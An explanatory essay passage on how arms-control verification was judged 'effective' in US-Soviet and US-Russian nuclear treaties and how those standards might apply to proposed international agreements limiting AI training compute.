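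In *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010), Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification under George W. Bush, reached the opposite conclusion: it would be incorrect to call the treaty effectively verifiable. She divided the problem into two questions, how verifiable the treaty is and whether that is good enough given the risk. In 1999 the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* had also said that it would be incorrect to call the nuclear test ban effectively verifiable.

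DeSutter judged how verifiable a treaty was by comparing the clarity of its limits with the ability of the United States to detect violations in time, allowing for the other side's efforts to hide them. She judged whether verification was effective by four factors: the other party's record of compliance, the danger from cheating, the difficulty of responding, and the treaty's restrictions on the United States. These closely resemble the four factors the arms control agency listed in 1976 for "adequate" verification, except that the agency's last factor was the treaty's political benefits and DeSutter's was its restrictions on the United States.

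Much of the argument about her first question concerned what New START had kept from the 1991 treaty. The table uses Woolf's figures.

| Measure | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 (15 of data and suspect sites, 10 of warheads, 3 of former sites) | 18 (10 at operating bases, 8 at other sites) |
| Russian facilities open to inspection | 60 | About 34 |
| Sharing of missile-test signals | Almost all tests | At most five tests a year |
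| Monitoring of new mobile missiles | Continuous, at assembly plants | Notice 48 hours before a missile leaves the plant |
| Recorded serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |

The fall from 28 inspections to 18 looks larger than it was. At an operating base, inspectors could now check the data and count the warheads on one missile in a single visit, which would have taken two inspections under START. Ten of the 18 visits were of this kind, so the total is equivalent to 28 START inspections. There were also fewer sites to inspect, 34 instead of 60, so the number of visits per site rose slightly. The Obama administration counted 73 facilities before and 27 after, and claimed almost twice as many inspections per facility. Whichever totals are used, American inspectors could still examine the warheads on only ten missiles a year.

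DeSutter thought these inspections would reveal little. If inspectors found six warheads on a missile they had expected to carry two, Russia would not necessarily have broken the treaty, because the treaty limited only the total number of warheads and Russia could move them between missiles. She was right about the total, but Russia also had to declare the number on each missile, so finding six warheads on a missile declared to carry two would expose a false declaration. START inspectors, by contrast, could check only that a missile carried no more than the number assigned to its type.

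She also dismissed the serial numbers as "verification by paint", because Russia would apply them itself and could put the same number on two missiles. Inspectors could catch a duplicate at a declared base by checking each number against the list for that site, but they would not visit a secret base.

DeSutter's objection to the loss of missile-test signals was stronger. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need them to verify New START, which neither limited the weight a missile could lift nor used tests to decide how many warheads to count. DeSutter replied that the signals help analysts work out how many warheads a new missile could carry. Woolf distinguishes information that is useful as intelligence from information that a government needs to verify a treaty. By this distinction, Gates was right that the United States did not need the signals to check compliance.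 But if Russia left the treaty or suddenly loaded extra warheads, the United States would want to know how many Russian missiles could hold, and DeSutter considered this danger when judging whether verification was effective.

She was alarmed to find that New START allowed concealment at missile bases, but START had contained the same clause, so she was wrong to see a difference between the treaties on this point.

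On her second question, DeSutter said that Russia had violated every agreement it had made with the United States, and that cheating and circumvention became more dangerous as arsenals shrank. The administration answered that the United States needed less verification than in 1991. Americans had studied Russia's missiles for fifteen years, and Woolf reports that Russia was adding only six or seven a year, down from dozens in the 1980s. Even if Moscow had hidden some missiles before START, they would now be old and probably in poor repair. Nitze had made a similar argument about hidden SS-20s.

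DeSutter also predicted very few violations, because she thought the treaty allowed Russia to do so much that it had no reason to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with her warning about the dangers of cheating. She could answer that legal expansion was dangerous too, but then much of her complaint was about what the treaty permitted, and better monitoring would not have changed that.

Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center argued that if the Senate rejected the treaty, there would be no inspections while negotiators spent years looking for something better, and monitoring satellites would lose one more legal protection. This is a good argument for ratifying the treaty, but like Brown's comparison of SALT II with no treaty, it does not show that verification was effective. DeSutter herself had separated the two questions a year earlier in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). She wrote that if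 effective verification was not attainable, officials should admit it, and the United States could still pursue the agreement if it was in the national interest.

Evidence from the treaty's early years favoured its supporters. In a paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project, Ifft judged verification "good enough" so far, at least from the American point of view. He cited the US government's finding that Russia was in compliance as of December 2012. DeSutter could reply that officials had based this finding on the same monitoring she considered too weak.

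### What a small advantage is worth

The test had changed little since 1979. Nitze had made explicit that a response must cancel the violator's gain, and Baker had added patterns of small violations. The tools had changed much more, because verification now used inspectors, data exchanges and serial numbers as well as satellites. But DeSutter and Thielmann were judging the same treaty and the same tools, and both were asking whether its verification was good enough. They disagreed partly about how well the tools would work, and partly about how far to trust Russia and how much harm a Russian violation could do.

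Krass thought the argument over adequacy was ultimately about military doctrine, particularly whether a small lead in nuclear weapons brings a political advantage. People who shared Smith's view that nuclear weapons served mainly to deter a nuclear attack tended to accept Brown's double bind. Those who agreed with Perry that a lead could be used for coercion tended to demand stricter verification. Krass suspected, without hard evidence, that there was a similar division in Moscow, where officials content with equality might have been more willing to accept inspectors than those who wanted superiority.

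He preferred the test of military significance, partly because it would move the public argument from the details of monitoring to the role of military force, where he thought it belonged. But the test cannot settle that argument. Nitze rejected Carter's view of what was significant, yet later used "militarily significant" in his own definition. Both sides could accept the phrase because each could set its own threshold.

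The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is at one extreme. Rumsfeld told senators that the United States no longer sized its forces in response to Russia's and would reduce them whatever Russia did. On this view, even a large Russian violation would have given the United States no reason to build more weapons, so the treaty did not need verification provisions.

Ford uses the proposed ban on producing nuclear weapons material, which the Bush administration had judged impossible to verify effectively, to show how quickly the threshold for a militarily significant violation can fall. In 2009 China had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, and Ford thought that secret material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, such as Iran, material for one or two would be highly significant. The same monitoring might therefore be effective for a treaty among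 nuclear-armed states but ineffective for one that also included other states. If all states gave up nuclear weapons, a single hidden one would be militarily significant, and Ford expected verification to become an enormous obstacle.

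## What happened after violations were found or missed

Both standards require the United States to detect a violation in time to respond, and assume that it would respond. Fred Iklé, a Rand Corporation analyst who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned that assumption before Washington and Moscow had signed any nuclear arms treaty. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a government only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?"

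*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected violators to look for ways to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. Sanctions would be hard to keep up, since the injured country might care more about other policies. The remaining option was military measures, which could be "restorative", recreating the military situation that existed before the agreement, or punitive, leaving the violator worse off than if it had complied.

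Nitze's clause about denying the violator its benefit roughly requires restoring the balance, but Iklé thought restoration was a poor deterrent. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth ten points to a government and that the chance of detection is 90 per cent. If the other side only restores the balance, the cheater gains ten points one time in ten and otherwise loses nothing, for an average gain of one point. To make cheating a bad bet, the response must leave the cheater a little over one point worse off than if it had not cheated. Punishment also burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country spends more on defence and risks a faster arms race.

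The table sets out how the United States reacted to six violations over the next sixty years.

| Violation | First American suspicion | American accusation | Main response | What the violator kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1980 | 1984 | Diplomatic protests | A large secret programme into the 1990s |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | "Almost certainly" a violation, January 1984; a violation, February 1985 | Six years of diplomatic pressure | Nothing |
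| SS-25 missile | By early 1984 | Probable violation, January 1984 | US stopped observing SALT II, 1986 | The missile |
| SS-23 missiles held by Soviet allies | Early 1990 | February 1991 | Requests to destroy them | Nothing lasting |
| 9M729 cruise missile | 2008 | July 2014 | US left the INF Treaty, 2019 | The missile |
| Suspension of New START | Announced openly, February 2023 | At once | US withheld its own data but kept to the limits | Secrecy about its warheads |

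### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could also guide interceptors, so it might be the first step towards a nationwide defence, which the treaty banned. Large radars were well suited to a treaty limit because they took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide.

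In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) report in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that work had probably begun in 1981 or 1982. The receiver building eventually stood 270 feet high. The United States had overlooked it for a year or more, perhaps because analysts had no particular reason to search that region. A radar begun in 1981 could hardly have been ready before 1986, so the United States still had about three years to respond.

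Former Soviet officials say they first chose a legal site at Norilsk, but building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. They knew the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty. They also expected the Americans to find the radar quickly, but thought Washington would treat it as a technical violation. If this account is true, near-certain detection did not deter them because they expected a mild response, as Iklé had warned. Brown's double bind did not cover a violation that one side thought trivial and the other thought serious.

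Soviet delegates at first claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. Even critics of Reagan's policy found this unconvincing, since the radar faced the horizon and could not scan straight up. In May 1986, Reagan announced that he would respond to Soviet violations by continuing existing missile and missile-defence programmes, speeding up work on a new cruise missile and no longer observing the SALT II limits. None of these steps was aimed specifically at Krasnoyarsk. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. Pentagon officials wanted Reagan to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to end the ABM Treaty, but the State Department objected and he never did.

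American officials kept insisting that the Soviet Union tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar. Gorbachev offered to halt construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, and later offered to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister called it a "clear violation". Koch and colleagues credit steady pressure from the top of the American government, but also Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and more control over his military. They also examine Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. Of the four cases, only Krasnoyarsk ended peacefully in compliance.

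The radar never went into service, so the Soviet Union gained nothing from it. But the pressure took six years to work, and on the usual schedule the radar could have been finished by 1989. A less accommodating Soviet leader might have completed it.

Americans also disagreed about how much the radar mattered. A December 1985 White House report said the violation went "to the heart of the ABM Treaty". The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and members of Congress who visited it in 1987 thought it poorly suited to directing interceptors. If they were right, the violation mainly saved the Soviet Union money, since it could legally have closed the same gap with a radar at Norilsk.

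### A missile that Moscow kept

SALT II allowed each side one new type of light long-range missile. The Soviet Union used this allowance for the SS-24 and then tested the SS-25, which it described as an improved version of an older missile. American intelligence noticed the SS-25 well before it was deployed. A Senate speech in the Congressional Record, given while the missile was still experimental, mentions ten months of intelligence reports on it.

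Reagan responded to Soviet violations mainly by deciding to stop observing SALT II. He had promised to respect the treaty only as long as Moscow did. But he also said that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union. This gave Moscow little reason to give up the SS-25. It kept the missile, and START later made it legal. Dewey complained in 1987 that Moscow had suffered almost no political or military consequences for its violations. Western trade continued, and renewed arms talks had delayed American weapons such as the MX.

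It is harder to say how much the Soviet Union gained. As far as American intelligence could tell, the SS-25 carried one warhead, and by Shearer's reasoning single-warhead missiles give neither side much incentive to strike first. A member of the substantive school could have accepted the missile calmly. By 1988, however, its similarity to the SS-20 had made the INF Treaty harder to verify, which few people could have predicted in 1984.

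### The assessment of 1993

The Senate approved START in 1992 on the condition that the president list the Soviet actions that had violated the main nuclear treaties since SALT I and those that had complied, and compare the military significance of the two groups. President Clinton sent Congress the report in May 1993 (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Soviet Treaty Compliance*).

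Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the condition on the Foreign Relations Committee staff, was unimpressed by the report. By his count, it contained 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. Officials had also dropped "military significance" from the title the Senate had given it. On the INF Treaty, they said only that its achievements had, on balance, "strengthened western security".

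Most of the INF violations in the report were minor. Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty required missiles and launchers to travel separately, and notified the Americans of these trips. They parked some SS-20s just outside two of the sites where the missiles were due to be destroyed. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. Hafemeister attributes most of this to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and thinks none of it was militarily significant.

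The SS-23 case was more troubling. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 of these shorter-range missiles but did not declare another 72 that it had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them in early 1990, more than two years after the treaty was signed, and only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. American intelligence had missed nearly a quarter of the total. American negotiators had never asked about missiles supplied to allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty.

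The treaty eliminated Soviet missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads, and 72 SS-23s with one warhead each would have added about 2 per cent to that. This is the comparison the Senate wanted, and it supports Hafemeister's view that the treaty gained the United States far more than it lost through the violations. He was, however, defending a condition he had helped to prepare. The SS-23s also show that American intelligence could miss a whole group of missiles, and it might have missed a larger group in the same way.

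The United States also made at least one accusation it later withdrew. In 1987 six American agencies split evenly over whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, and Reagan sided with those who thought so. The agencies disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from the shock waves it sent through the ground. Rock at the Soviet site carried the waves better than rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. Measurements at the site in 1988 supported the lower estimates, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990. If Reagan had responded quickly and harshly, as Iklé's argument seems to recommend, he would probably have punished the Soviet Union for something it had not done.

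### The 9M729

INF inspections ended in 2001, and Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed a party to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for deployment on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

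The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* dates the first American concerns to 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress about them in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile, the 9M729, in December 2016. Russia did not admit the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said the missile could not reach 500 kilometres.

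The United States had about eight years between its first concerns and Russia's deployment of the 9M729, but it did not begin work on a missile of its own until December 2017. The Trump administration also announced economic measures against organisations that had helped make the 9M729. In October 2018 Trump said the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation and the fact that China had never joined. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

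In 2014 testimony published by Brookings, the former American diplomat Steven Pifer explained why a faster response was difficult. Withdrawing from the INF Treaty would free Russia to deploy as many missiles as it liked, while the United States had no equivalent to deploy and perhaps no ally willing to accept one. The United States might have to reveal how it had collected its evidence to prove the violation, but without proof it could be blamed for ending the treaty. Pifer recommended pressing Russia while continuing to comply, as Reagan had done over Krasnoyarsk. But Gorbachev had wanted better relations, whereas some Russian officials had been complaining about the INF Treaty since 2005.

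Military significance was not a clear signal for action either. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although it could undermine other agreements. In late 2018 Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had deployed several battalions and could use the missile to coerce NATO allies. These views are compatible, because a deployment may become significant only as it grows from a few missiles to several battalions. But officials who wait until then lose much of the time that early detection gave them.

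Russia kept the missile that led the United States to quit the INF Treaty. Ukrainian officials say that Russia fired it at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). One reportedly flew 1,200 kilometres, which would contradict Russia's account of the missile's range. Russia ended a voluntary moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles in August 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv says Russia using missile that sank INF treaty against Ukraine* (2025), though by the American account it had been deploying them since 2016.

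### New START without inspectors

Russia announced its suspension of New START in February 2023, so the United States did not have to detect it, but the suspension weakened its ability to detect other violations. The treaty would have entitled American inspectors to 54 visits over the three years until it expired, including 30 at which they could count the warheads on a missile. They made none, so officials could not certify Russia's warhead total for 2024.

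The United States withheld its own treaty data in return. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), it kept to the treaty's weapons limits until the treaty expired in February 2026 and appeared to stay within them afterwards. This was a cautious choice, since adding warheads might have led Russia to do the same. But Russia gained secrecy about its warheads while American forces stayed within the limits.

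Officials judged New START effectively verifiable in 2010 on the assumption that inspections would continue. Neither standard covers what should happen if the other party ends them. A treaty can therefore meet the standard when the Senate votes and fail it later, even with no change in its text and no proof of a hidden weapon.

### Biological weapons and the forecast of significance

The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and in 1976 the American arms control agency accepted this because it predicted cheating would not upset the military balance. Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little by joining.

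The Soviet Union was meanwhile expanding its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious but learned the programme's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to a joint process with the United States and Britain to resolve the matter, but never let their inspectors into its military biological laboratories.

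The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this failure led them to doubt American evidence in general. Iklé had warned that evidence would have to look authoritative and impartial before the public would support a response.

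The agency's 1976 judgement exposes a weakness in both standards. If officials predict that no violation of a treaty will be militarily significant, the standards are met without any verification, even if the prediction is wrong. Soviet leaders evidently did not share the agency's prediction, or they would not have spent so much on biological weapons. Advances in genetics were also making it possible to design more dangerous germs, so a prediction that was reasonable in 1976 might not stay reasonable.

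Errors in a prediction of this kind can also be hard to discover, because intelligence agencies search hardest for what they consider important. If they underestimate a threat, they are less likely to find the evidence that would correct them. Something similar happened at Krasnoyarsk, where analysts had little reason to look for a radar in the wrong place.

The SALT-era definition covered any cheating that posed "a significant military risk", and a secret Soviet stock of smallpox surely posed one, even if it did not change the balance between the two nuclear powers. Defenders of the agency could reply that its prediction came true. The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war with the United States, and American nuclear forces deterred it throughout. The convention also made biological weapons illegitimate, which Koch and colleagues consider a good reason to have such a treaty even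 if some parties cheat.

### Was it caught in time?

Supporters of arms control can point out that no known violation of the nuclear treaties changed the strategic balance. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was operational, the SS-25 before it was deployed, and the 9M729 missile years before it entered service. It missed the SS-23s, but there were few of them. In 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the military's Joint Staff had repeatedly rated the risk from gaps in monitoring START as low. On this view, the mild responses were sensible, because a government should not start an arms race over a violation that does it little harm.

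Critics see the same mild consequences as proof that detection achieved little. The Soviet Union kept the SS-25 and Russia kept the 9M729, and in both cases the United States responded mainly by abandoning limits that the other side was already breaking. Senator Wallop, who later voted against the INF Treaty, thought arguments about the legal details of violations distracted Americans from the state of their own forces. He and Iklé both thought violations should have led to more military spending.

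The record supports the first group on detecting nuclear violations and the second on responding to them. The nuclear violations had little effect largely because an extra type of missile or a misplaced radar could not do much to a country with thousands of warheads. The biological programme is the hardest case for the optimists, because it was large and dangerous and the United States did not understand it for more than fifteen years.

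Koch and colleagues recommend that officials identify the most likely violations before signing a treaty and decide, as far as possible, how they would respond. They admit that this would be politically awkward. A president asking the Senate to approve a treaty would also have to explain how he planned to respond to violations.

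## Which standard an AI agreement could meet

Nitze's definition entered writing on AI policy in February 2021, in Mittelsteadt's brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mittelsteadt wrote about military machines such as drones, and he wanted inspectors to be able to tell whether AI could control a particular function, such as firing a weapon. He assumed that a determined government would find ways to deceive them. Following Nitze, he argued that verification was still worthwhile because it only had to catch the deception in time to act. He also wanted verification to discourage cheating, which a method may do even if it can't guarantee timely detection, as long as a government can't be sure of escaping it.

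Later proposals have mostly concerned the compute that developers use to train large AI models. Developers train a model by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and inspectors can count chips. Compute therefore has much the same role in these proposals as launchers had in SALT, and Shearer's warning about limiting whatever is easiest to count also applies.

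### What preparation could achieve

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers could spread a training run across many small sites, better algorithms would quickly reduce the compute needed, and a treaty might have to cover AI systems that armies and intelligence agencies use for secret work. In one of its schemes, states would fit simple monitoring hardware in data centres and build a special data centre that both sides had checked. Computers there would examine each side's secret records and report only whether that side had kept the rules.

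Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent "layers" of verification:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Readings from the power meters would show roughly how much computing a data centre had done in total. The operator would declare every large job it had run, and the verifiers would repeat parts of some jobs to check the declarations. If the declared jobs added up to less than the total, the operator would have to explain the difference.

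Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think work on this scale carries distinctive risks, and that checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on less powerful computers, perhaps even consumers' own. They give 90 per cent confidence as an example of what a government might accept. Their approach is close to Nitze's, since it lets small violations go in order to catch large ones. Harack and colleagues leave the required level of certainty to governments.

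None of this is ready to use against a capable state. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that the vast majority of the methods it covers still need years of research.

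### A much lower limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the danger calls for much tighter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they believe that an AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task could cause human extinction if developers built it before they knew how to control it. They write that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has four main rules:

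- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further train an existing one with more than 10²³.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
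- Governments must restrict research that would make training more efficient.

These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the cap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

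### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would find nothing different about it. They say that chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to a footnote, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.

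They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese leadership would make sure its developers ignored it. They think China would welcome a treaty because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They would rather the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips and chipmaking equipment it needs. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies could last five to ten years.

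The example of the legal brief is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a compute cap, because inspectors would only have to measure how much training had taken place. Export controls, the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer, also depend on keeping track of chips, so if smuggling makes a count of chips unreliable, it weakens export controls too. Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly this tracking works at present. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have tried to use restricted chips through cloud services.

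Defenders of export controls could answer that the controls don't have to be as reliable as a treaty. Controls that stop half the chips from reaching China still slow it down, but a treaty that China ignored would hold back only the United States. This is a good answer if China would cheat on a large scale, but not if verification could keep its cheating small.

### What inspectors might learn

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, published by War on the Rocks, considers a more modest bargain. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could train models as large as they liked. Each would get a warning of what the other was doing. Daley argues that even this could fail, because the information that proves compliance also reveals secrets. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may learn how fast a country can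 bring chips into use, where its shortages are and which data centres do military work.

He thinks this problem reinforces itself. Suppose a government withholds detailed records because they would expose a laboratory's methods. The other side then has more doubts, which opponents of the agreement there use to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first government even more afraid of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because the software that detects a prohibited run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a government handed it over.

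Power readings are a good example. Harack and colleagues note that sampling a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes reveal the data it is processing, even if the chip is designed to keep that data confidential. Combined readings for many chips would avoid this danger and still show roughly how much computing had taken place, but they would be less useful for telling a permitted job from a prohibited one.

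Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre to solve this problem. Both governments would inspect its programs beforehand, and its computers would release only a verdict. Daley wants a similar system that would let the inspected country check exactly what the other side had collected, kept and disclosed. He doubts that anyone has shown it would work against a hostile state. It also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the verdicts with satellite pictures, job advertisements and other information they have.

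### A thousand hidden chips

The MIRI draft contains enough numbers to test Nitze's definition on an example. An H100 can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent efficiency, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand of these chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about five years.

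Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times because they assume 50 per cent efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast. The last column of the table shows how easy they think it would be to find a cluster of each size.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second each | Time with 8-bit arithmetic | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
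| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Below this size, perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

The clusters that are easiest to find could also break the cap fastest. A government that noticed 10,000 hidden chips only when they started running would have at most three days before they broke it. The warning would have to come earlier, while the violator was buying the chips, connecting the power and recruiting staff. Supporters of SALT II similarly counted the years between a weapon's first tests and its deployment as warning time.

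However, a violator may already have the chips, as the Soviet Union had its SS-20s in 1987. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand H100s would be 1 per cent of the lower figure and would draw about 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues do not expect power monitoring to find a cluster that small, so inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, informants and intelligence.

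A violator could also misuse chips in a declared data centre. If the meters at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to within 1 per cent, the work of 1,000 chips could fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. The smallest activity they aim to catch is perhaps 2,000 chips working for two months, which would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A system built to their specification might therefore miss a run that broke the MIRI cap.

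Suppose American intelligence does become suspicious of a building with 1,000 hidden chips. Under the draft, the accused government has five days to explain itself. Once the United States and China have both agreed to an inspection, the accused government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Even if both agreed immediately, these two steps would take six days, so the suspicion would have to arise by day 23 of a 29-day run for inspectors to arrive before it ended. With 8-bit arithmetic, the suspicion would have to arise within the first six days. An accuser could skip the explanation and request an inspection at once, but both governments would still have to agree.

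Somebody would then have to stop the run. The draft lists trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans, which would be unlikely to change a government's mind within a month. It also allows cyber sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The United States took years to respond to most of the Soviet and Russian violations it found, and none of those responses was an attack. A run in a declared data centre would be easier to stop, because the draft would let the two leading governments fit chips with a remote switch, but this would not help with unregistered chips.

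### How large a violation would matter

A training run slightly above the cap of 10²⁴ operations would probably not be militarily significant. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with three times that many operations and anyone can download it, so a secret model of the same quality would give its owner very little advantage. Scher and colleagues chose the cap because they expected models below it to be safe and wanted some margin for error.

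A compute cap can pass Nitze's test if it is set far enough below the level at which models become dangerous. Suppose that level is 10²⁶ operations. A thousand hidden chips would take almost eight years to reach it. A government would need about 100,000 chips to reach it in a month, and a cluster of that size is easy to find. The United States could miss many small violations and still have a good chance of discovering any that mattered.

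But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and the same thousand chips could finish it in 36 days instead of eight years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the necessary compute sevenfold on its own.

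The same trend threatens the limit on unmonitored chips. If the computing power needed for training fell threefold each year, training that needs 1,000 H100s today would need about 12 after four years, fewer than the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. If it fell tenfold each year, training would drop below that limit in two years. Better chips would use less electricity and so be easier to hide, though they would not change the count, because the draft measures computing power in H100s. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient chips as well as on training methods.

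Missiles improved between 1987 and 1991, but a hundred extra warheads gave about the same military advantage in both years. In AI, a threshold for a significant violation could be sensible when officials sign an agreement but badly out of date by the next presidential election. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute can last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models' abilities spread.

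Scher and colleagues want to halt the research itself, which is harder to verify. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and they propose interviewing people who work in or near the restricted fields and tracking where they are employed. These measures might reveal a large secret programme, but Scher and colleagues admit that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. Nitze's argument about hidden missiles would not apply here, because an algorithm needs no repair shops and does not decay in storage.

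### Denying the benefit of a copied model

Nitze's clause about denying the violator the benefit of the violation added little to the older definition when the two sides were counting missiles. For AI, it may be the hardest part to satisfy. A trained model is a file that its owners can copy to ordinary storage devices and keep anywhere, so no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot recall models whose weights have already been released, so their draft only limits further training of them.

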